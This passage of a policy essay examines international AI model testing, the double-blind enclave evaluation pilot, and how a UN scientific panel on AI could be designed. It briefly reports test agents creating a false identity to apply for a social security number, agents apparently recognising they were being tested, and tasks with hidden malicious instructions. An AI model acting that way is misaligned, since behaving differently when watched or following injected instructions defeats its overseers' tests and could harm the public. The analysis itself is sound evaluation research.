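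In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two freely available models 119 hacking tasks from two public collections. They agreed on baseline settings and then varied one at a time. The choice of task collection mattered most, and most of the settings made little difference, though one model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers. Joint authorship did not prevent mistakes in the write-up, which names some 70 contributors. The model that did worse is Model E in the main analysis but Model F in the closing summary. The Canadian and French sections also give the larger agent's English pass rate as 57 and 60 per cent respectively, without explaining the difference.

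Seah and colleagues identified the models only by letters, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same models or use the scores to decide whether to allow one of them. In all three exercises, the institutes said they cared more about method than results. That was sensible for new partners, but it didn't address the hardest problem, because no government had to accept an unwelcome finding about one of its own leading companies.

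American involvement also declined. The US institute helped to lead the first exercise and contributed analysis to the second, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the third. CAISI had replaced the institute only a month before, so the absence may reflect reorganisation more than loss of interest. The testers still used CAISI's software for one of the two sets of hacking tasks.

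### The American and British tests before release

The two institutes with the best access to unreleased models, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), also worked together in late 2024. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October, and described the tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They then tested OpenAI's o1. Each company received the findings before releasing its model.

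These were joint tests in a looser sense. The US AISI and UK AISI ran "separate but complementary tests" of o1's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They had taken the same approach to Claude, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the American results on biology were published but the British ones weren't. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the institutes' findings in an area where a second opinion would have been especially valuable.

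Dividing the work makes sense when a company grants access for only a short time, because the institutes can test for more dangers. But it does little to help an official who distrusts one of the institutes. She would learn more if both had run even a few of the same tasks and published their scores.

### What the shared guidance covers

After workshops in San Diego in 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. In it, they tell testers to grade every model by the same criteria. Testers may give models different instructions to find out what each can do at its best, but they should record what they tried and why. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform noticeably worse on one service than on another.

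One rule that directly addresses the problem behind the reading scores is that testers should divide their tasks into separate sets for exploring, tuning and final scoring. With 100 tasks, they might look closely at 5, adjust their instructions on 70 and use the last 25 only for the published score. If they also adjusted the instructions on those 25, the score would partly measure how well the instructions had been fitted to those questions.

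The rule makes scores less precise. For a model that succeeds about half the time, a score based on 25 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. With 400 tasks in the final set, the error would fall to 2.5 points, but institutes seldom have that many good tasks about building weapons or attacking power stations. The members treat the proportions as a rule of thumb and accept that a large collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

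The guidance mainly concerns automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and most problems specific to testing agents. The joint study of Kimi K3 tested both agents and safeguards, so the agreed method largely doesn't cover the results that governments are most likely to dispute. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to work on agents next.

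They also based the document on NIST's draft guidance and repeatedly refer readers to it. That should make the document easy for Washington to accept, much as American leadership did for the ozone assessments, but it doesn't show that American officials would accept a method that originated elsewhere.

### Tests of a rival's models

China is not a member of the Network, which has tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models were also one-sided, because CAISI, an American agency, chose the tasks, ran the models and published the comparison. The Kimi K3 study was fairer because leading American models faced the same simulated attacks, but two allies still chose the attacks.

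A Chinese developer could check only part of such a comparison. Moonshot AI could repeat the tests on its own model if the institutes shared their simulated network. It could not repeat the tests on the American models, because the institutes used versions that the public can't access. CAISI has published its software for one collection of hacking tasks, though, so a laboratory in Shanghai could run those tasks just as the testers in London did.

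The table lists objections that a Chinese developer or official might raise, and how far a shared protocol could settle them.

| Possible objection | Could a shared protocol settle it? |
|---|---|
| The testers ran a faulty or weakened copy of the model | Yes, if the developer confirms the copy and both sides first reproduce a known score |
| The instructions suited American models better | Mostly, if each developer may tune the instructions on practice tasks |
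| The grader misjudged the answers | Mostly, if graders from both countries mark the same sample without knowing which model wrote it |
| The testers chose tasks on which Chinese models do badly | Partly, if each side writes half the tasks |
| The answers marked as harmful or false are neither | Only where both governments accept the same definition |
| The result does not justify restricting the model | No |

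If each side wrote half the tasks, they could also run a simple check for slant. Suppose an American model solves 70 per cent of the American tasks and 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, while a Chinese model solves 50 and 60 per cent. The American model leads by 20 points on the first half and 12 on the second, so its lead differs by 8 points depending on who wrote the tasks. The two sides could then investigate why. The Americans might have picked unfair tasks, or the Chinese developer might have seen some of the Chinese tasks before or trained its model on similar problems.

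### Checking results without giving up secrets

Governments that face the disclosure dilemma might still allow some checking. The simplest way is to let a second institute repeat the test, as Britain could do with many American results. The first institute would have to share its test tasks, and Thurnherr warns that detailed test methods could help a criminal elicit the abilities they measure. A British replication would also do little to reassure Beijing.

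Institutes can also fix their protocol in advance by writing down the tasks, settings and scoring rules before they see any results. This stops them from trying several methods and publishing the one that suits them. An institute can keep its plan secret and publish only the plan's hash before testing. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the institute later shows the plan to a sceptical partner, the partner can use the hash to confirm that nothing has changed.

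Keeping test questions secret from a model's developer protects the test, because a model trained on the questions may reproduce the answers and score above its real ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. But secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to trust, because they can't judge whether the questions were fair. Releasing a random sample after the test would let them inspect some of the questions, but testers couldn't use those again.

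An institute that tests a model by sending secret questions to a company's servers reveals those questions to the company. The alternative has been for the company to hand over the model, which few will do for an outsider. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of a third option. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explained that the company would not see the questions and the testers would not see the model.

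### How the double-blind pilot worked

The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area where a chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running inside the enclave, and anyone with the public version of that software can check that the hash matches. This check, called attestation, lets both sides confirm what the enclave will do with their secrets before they send any.

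The two sides first check the enclave's signed hash. The company then uploads its model, and the testers upload their questions and scoring program. Each reviews the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out. The blacked-out parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the recipients they agreed on in advance. The side that set up the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

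Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. In a 2024 trial of the same software, Anthropic and the British institute had used only an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

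Trask and colleagues did not publish the scores, so the pilot is evidence about secrecy rather than about Gemini's safety. The pilot also fell short of the full design because Google's model depended on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI went ahead knowing that the testers could not inspect all of this code or limit it to approved functions.

The testers still had to trust several companies. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, and anyone who obtained the secret keys could fake the signatures. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Google's role was more awkward because in this pilot it was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the owner. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not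 fully rebuild the operating system from its public code to check it.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the test questions, and it would have risked a great deal for little gain. Honest mistakes are a more likely danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a different enclave system, eight of them serious. One problem was that the system loaded some settings after taking the hash, so a malicious insider could have added harmful code without changing the hash.

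The list of trusted companies is a bigger obstacle for rival governments. A Chinese institute that used this arrangement would have to rely on Intel, NVIDIA and Google, all American companies, and an American institute would be unlikely to accept a Chinese cloud running on Chinese chips. They could rent computers in a third country, which would remove the cloud provider's conflict of interest but not the need to trust the chipmakers. Singapore's part in the pilot is more encouraging because it shows that a state without a leading AI company can put secret questions to a foreign company's model.

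Scale is a further problem. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said such methods would have to become significantly more efficient before they could work for leading models. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, though they took that figure from an NVIDIA article about its chips. They now consider legal agreements and code reviews the main source of delay. But their model ran on a single chip, and the largest models would need many linked enclaves, which they have not yet tried.

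### What a checked score leaves open

Every test of an unreleased model still needs the developer's cooperation. Google chose to offer a small model and accepted the terms. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline. The enclave also tests whatever model the company uploads, which might differ from the one it later sells. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions techniques for detecting such changes from the model's answers, but their limits are poorly understood.

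A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. In the third exercise, one agent was asked to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number, and it did so while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use. Human graders found at least seven English cases in which the agents seemed to recognise a simulation. There could have been more, because the Network's guidance warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. If this distorts a result, repeating the test elsewhere would probably produce the same distortion.

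Even an accurate score can mislead readers about danger. In some tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the agents in the third exercise scored better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Another team could reproduce the score and wrongly conclude that Farsi speakers were better protected.

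The Kimi K3 study leaves even more room for disagreement. With one success in ten attempts, the usual 95 per cent range for the model's true success rate runs from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Suppose that American and Chinese officials nevertheless agreed on 10 per cent. If an attacker can make n separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

An official who thinks defenders would block the attacker after three attempts would put the chance of a successful attack at 27 per cent, while one who expects twenty attempts to go unnoticed would put it at 88 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test can't show which official is right.

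Countries might agree on the danger and still disagree about what to do. Thurnherr argues that institutes should try to reach a shared view of how likely a harm is, but that each country may reasonably want to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

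## How an international AI panel could be designed

The rules of an international panel determine who chooses its questions, who can change its text and who sees its evidence. All of these can affect whether a sceptical government believes the panel's findings. The IPCC, the Safety Report and the UN Panel divide these powers very differently.

### Three ways to write a report

A plenary of all the IPCC's member states sets its procedures, including the rules on conflicts of interest, and governments help define what each report will cover. Appointed scientists then write the report in working groups, mostly from peer-reviewed research. Governments review the drafts, and their delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that dislikes a sentence has to argue against it in front of other governments, and it can't easily disown a sentence it has accepted. Pouget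 and colleagues think governments' involvement helps findings pass directly into national and international policy. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, works in much the same way but scrutinizes the summary in less detail. Oweke puts the IPBES cycle at three years, about half the IPCC's.

Governments have a much smaller role in the Safety Report. They nominate people to an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts, but the chair decides what to change. Britain limited the first edition to the risks of general-purpose AI, which excluded tools such as facial recognition, and initially gave the project a mandate of only one year. The writers could use research that no journal had reviewed, because much of the best work on AI is published that way. They finished an interim version in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. The drawback of this faster process is that no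 government has agreed to any particular sentence.

Governments set out the UN Panel's mandate in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 experts serve for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer, and none may work for the UN. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Military AI is outside their remit. Governments don't approve the text of the reports, but the co-chairs take questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

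At a briefing in June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio explained how the Panel's members wrote their first report. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group met weekly to make urgent decisions. At the end, each member could accept or reject the whole report. Nobody rejected it, but a rejection would not have been a veto, because the Panel would have recorded it at the end of the text and published the report anyway.

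| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | All member governments | The UK government, for the first edition | The Panel's own leaders, within a short UN resolution |
| Who has the last word on the text | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad majority |
| Main evidence | Peer-reviewed research | Published research, including unreviewed papers | Existing research |
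| Time per report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

### Why governments left the rules vague

The UN Panel could have looked much more like the IPCC. In March 2025 the G77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, asked for a plenary of government representatives and a steering committee elected by member states, with independent scientists in working groups. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) argued that a panel needed both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and therefore separate roles for states and experts. A country without an AI institute has few other ways to get its questions onto the agenda. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries.

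Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, tried several compromises. Their first draft, described in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, proposed a 20-member expert committee appointed by the secretary-general and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. In Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), civil-society groups objected that the draft did not make this structure clear enough and called for stronger safeguards against corporate capture and domination by states.

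In May the negotiators proposed a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that a separate committee, half elected by that plenary and half appointed by the secretary-general, would have chosen the experts. The June draft was less detailed, but the developing countries still couldn't support it, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025).

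The resolution governments adopted in August included neither the plenary nor the appointment committee. The secretary-general would propose the members and the General Assembly would appoint them. Governments did not specify how the Panel should review drafts, settle disagreements or handle conflicts of interest that members disclosed. The Panel's leaders were left to fill these gaps, which Oweke attributes to political expediency.

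Wealthy countries therefore got most of the independence they wanted, but the United States voted against the Panel's members less than six months later. A plenary probably would not have prevented this. American delegates could have challenged the text there, but so could Russian and Chinese delegates, and a standing assembly of states would have looked even more like a claim to authority over AI.

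Governments also kept control over whether the Panel's mandate continues, which they can decide at a review planned for 2027, before the first members finish their terms. The experts know that governments can't edit the Panel's reports but could still change or end the Panel.

### Criticism of the UN Panel's independence

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown it was independent of either industry or governments. They noted that the report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. The Panel had not published its members' interests either. The researchers stressed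 that none of this was evidence of capture.

Tucker and colleagues also criticised the Panel's use of evidence and its priorities. Its members had warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but relied heavily on developers' evidence for claims about what AI can do. They had given catastrophic risks from the most advanced models more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how they ranked the topics. Tucker and colleagues thought these priorities resembled the research interests of some prominent members.

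The critics also have institutional ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Such ties are common in a small field, which is a good reason to disclose them but not to assume that they determine people's conclusions.

Oweke points out that four of the Panel's members work for technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. He also describes governments as unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies support the Panel, because UN bodies compete for money and influence over AI. But according to the UN's *FAQ*, that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat. Guterres acknowledged in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that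 the office also helped to screen the candidates.

The donors came under scrutiny again in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A donor with money in an AI company might prefer a mild report, but one who backed a company out of concern about AI safety might prefer an alarming one, so readers can't tell from the ties alone which way to correct the findings.

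Critics disagree about which way the Panel leans. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. He thinks warnings about existential risk suit the industry because they make its products sound powerful. Kratsios, the American science adviser, regards concern about existential risk as an ideological danger to progress. The Panel might please both men by writing less about catastrophic risk, but it would then be choosing its findings to suit its readers.

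Most of the replies come from June, before these criticisms appeared. Ressa told the General Assembly that governments and companies were bound to take an interest in the Panel, but that interest was different from interference. She said members had to keep their disclosures up to date, and that the Panel strictly limited who could attend meetings or see documents. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. These replies reasonably address who controls the text, but they don't meet the demand for public declarations, because outsiders cannot judge interests that members disclose only in private.

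Ressa said that any member could refuse to support a passage and "that dissent stays visible". The only record of disagreement that Tucker and colleagues found in the report was a general statement that no member endorsed every point. Both could be right if members could see one another's objections but readers could not. The final vote probably helped keep objections from readers, since a member who disputed three findings out of a hundred would be unlikely to reject the whole report. Britain's representative asked whether the Panel would publish its methods and how members had shared the drafting with others. The co-chairs did not address this in their spoken replies.

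### Who should review the findings

Requiring governments to approve a report is the most direct way to reassure a state that fears others will use it against them. Approval also makes strong findings more persuasive, but it causes delays and dilutes the wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a compromise in which a council of states could change the wording only by a two-thirds majority, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote. In a council of 40, a change would need 27 votes, so neither the United States nor China could force one through with a few allies.

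Footnotes that let governments dissent from specific passages may be more useful than the votes. In 2026 Washington could only sign the Safety Report or refuse. With footnotes, it could have rejected the passages on loss of control and accepted those on cyberattacks. However, footnotes would give every government an easy way to dismiss inconvenient findings. A council of states would also do nothing to reassure officials who object to the UN's authority.

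National institutes could take part without giving their governments a say over the wording. They could contribute test results, which would address the argument that national assessors have better evidence. They could also act as formal reviewers, publishing comments on a draft that the panel would have to answer one by one. CAISI's involvement could make a report easier for the US government to accept, as American leadership probably did for ozone. But the panel might come to depend on institutes that can withhold results, or defer to them as the IMF deferred to large central banks. Countries without institutes would also have less influence. Uganda's representative told the June briefing that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI.

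Confirmation by a national academy helps reassure officials who suspect an international panel of bias, as the American review of the IPCC may have done in 2001. The review is quick if the academy only checks the panel's reasoning, but it can't supply evidence that the panel lacked. The academy also has to look independent. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. If the American and Chinese academies reached different verdicts, each government could cite its own academy instead of the panel.

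### What readers should be able to check

Publishing the underlying data addresses doubts about both quality and bias. The UN Panel runs no tests, so it would instead list the studies its members considered, who funded each one, and which ones they left out and why. Readers could then see how many claims about a model's abilities were supported only by its developer's statements. The list would take time to prepare, and some evidence would be unsafe to publish because it would help attackers, though secure testing can protect some of that evidence.

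A panel that reports ranges and dissent helps readers judge how much to trust each finding. Suppose 30 members put the risk of a disaster at 10 per cent and the other 10 put it at 40. If the report gave only the majority view, readers would not know that a quarter of the experts thought the risk was four times higher. Ressa told governments that the consensus text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which would be true if every member had to agree to each sentence. But Bengio said the text sometimes reflected a sufficient majority, so some members may well be less concerned than the report suggests.

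Publishing dissent has a political drawback, because an official who wants to do nothing can quote the minority. A rival state's nominee might even dissent for that purpose. Requiring dissenters to give their reasons would make dissent harder to misuse, since readers could judge the argument.

A confidential annex would let governments share evidence that they can't publish, as the IAEA's members sometimes do. It is the strongest remedy for poor access but probably the hardest to arrange for AI. The UN Panel's members come from 33 countries, including Russia and China. If each of the 40 had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking an annex, the chance of at least one leak would be

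1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

With five readers, it would be about 5 per cent. But the other four-fifths of a 25-member panel, or seven-eighths of the UN Panel, would then have to trust those five colleagues. So would outsiders, which would bring back the suspicion that a joint panel is supposed to reduce. The UN's ban on military subjects would also exclude some of the evidence that intelligence agencies hold.

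### Conflicts, speed and policy advice

Rules on conflicts of interest address the fear that a panel's assessments will be slanted, but they cover only interests that members can list on a form. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing each member's interests and adding rules on when someone must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no country's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

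The EU (2025) went further and said that experts on the scientific panel supporting its AI law should be independent of every AI provider. A similar rule at the UN would exclude the four members from technology companies, and the panel would lose their knowledge of how the companies work. A milder rule would let them explain the evidence but not decide the wording about their employers' models. Neither rule would reassure an American official who distrusts a Chinese academic with no commercial ties. The limit of two members per country and the absence of a veto are more relevant to that concern.

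Rapid briefs can reduce delay. The Panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face breach as an "advance unedited version". It plans others on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and in June the European Union suggested nine topics. Each brief takes members' time from the annual report, and most were already attending two or three meetings a week. Oweke also notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny. A serious mistake in one could damage trust in the Panel more than a late report would, particularly among governments that already oppose it.

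Keeping findings separate from policy advice is meant to reassure governments that fear losing authority. India and Switzerland supported the separation at the June briefing, but the developing countries' bloc asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also wanted practical ones. A finance ministry with two people working on AI may get little from a list of risks without advice on how to respond.

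It is also hard to keep assessment separate from recommendations. At the report's July launch, Ressa said the Panel did not make recommendations and then urged governments to regulate "the persuasion and manipulation machinery", according to The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The point is sensible, since a failure in one country can spread to others. But an American official worried about the UN's ambitions would notice that "collective security" is also the principle behind the UN Security Council.

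### One finding in two designs

Suppose a university team tests whether a freely downloadable American model helps amateurs break into a simulated hospital network. Of 60 volunteers with the model, 24 succeed, compared with 12 of 60 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 36. An official in Washington who distrusts international panels initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the model materially helps real attackers.

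In a panel that worked like the IPCC, scientists might write that an AI model "materially increases" what untrained attackers can do. American delegates might ask to add "in one laboratory study", while China, which has urged the UN to encourage open-source AI, might resist any general statement about downloadable models. The delegates might eventually agree that some models may assist attackers under certain conditions.

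Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that a strongly worded warning would survive negotiation 30 per cent of the time if it were real and 3 per cent if it were not. Reading that warning would multiply her odds by ten and raise her estimate to 71 per cent. If a vague warning would emerge 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 57 per cent if it were not, reading it would raise her estimate only to 21 per cent. Approval by governments makes a clear warning very persuasive, but a clear warning seldom survives negotiation. People would probably also be using newer AI models by the time either warning appeared.

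Now suppose the UN Panel publishes a brief four weeks after the study, with some of the improvements above. The brief gives the numbers and the range. Thirty-six members call the effect material, and four explain why they think the simulated network was too easy to attack. The university team sends its test materials to CAISI and to a laboratory in Shanghai. The official suspects the Panel of exaggerating, so the brief only doubles her odds, to 1 to 2 (33 per cent). Two months later CAISI repeats the trial with new volunteers and gets a similar result. She trusts CAISI, so its result multiplies her odds by six, to 3 to 1 (75 per cent).

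Most of her change of mind came from CAISI. The Panel contributed by bringing the study to the institute's attention and making it easy to repeat. If CAISI were too busy to repeat the study, or the White House stopped it from publishing, she might stay at 33 per cent. Even at 75 per cent, she might oppose restrictions on an American product.

The choice between the two designs would matter more to officials elsewhere. A health ministry in Nairobi that trusted the Panel could warn its hospitals after four weeks. If governments had to approve the text, the ministry would wait longer for a sentence containing almost no information. But if the university team had made a mistake, the fast brief would do more harm, because hospitals might spend money on the wrong defences before anyone repeated the trial.

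### One panel or several

The best argument for a single universal panel is that it would give every government the same evidence to start from, including governments that can't produce their own. Oweke thinks that if the UN Panel failed, no other institution could match its combination of scope, representation and standing. The main objection is that no panel can be fast, inclusive and technically deep at once. Pouget and colleagues doubted in 2024 that any single body could be all three. They warned against a scientist-led panel at the UN, which they thought might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

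The UN chose roughly that design, and the results so far support only half of the warning. The central message of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, is hardly diluted. But the Panel has not won over the United States, and some governments that support it want more attention to development.

Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports. Scientists would write one every year on the most advanced systems, and the Network, the OECD or the International Science Council might host it. Governments would help write the other at the UN over several years, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Pouget and colleagues' best argument is that different readers need different information. An official deciding whether to fund AI in schools, for example, needs a different report from one worried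 about cyberattacks.

The main objection to having two reports is that governments could pick whichever suited them. The reports are also less independent than they look, because Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, and Ressa said that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis. A government that reads the same warning in both should not count it twice. Different chairs and separate searches of the research would make the reports more independent, but the shared staff and joint events that Pouget and colleagues suggest for coordination would reduce that independence.

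A small group of AI powers would have the best access to models and would need to trust the fewest people with secrets. The United States and China could start with questions where their interests overlap, such as whether a model helps terrorists attack power stations. If they agreed on a finding, neither government could easily blame it on foreign bias. But each could block anything about its own companies, and the group might collapse the next time they quarrelled over trade. Countries outside the group would have to accept conclusions from the two states with the most to gain from restricting everyone else's AI.

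The remaining option is a panel that mainly serves other countries and doesn't need approval from Washington or Beijing. Morocco's representative gave the best argument for it in June, when he complained that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies creating it. Such a panel could help most governments even if both AI powers ignored it. The UN Panel already partly fits this model, since its named government donors are Germany, Japan and Spain. Its members could focus on what those governments can control, such as which models their hospitals buy and how they protect their power grids.

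The main objection to a panel without American support is that it might not get access to the most advanced models. The US government tried to delay even Britain's access to them. The panel would have to rely on published research, tests of released models and whatever companies chose to share. It could tell governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's a good deal about the systems already in use there, but much less about those due next year.
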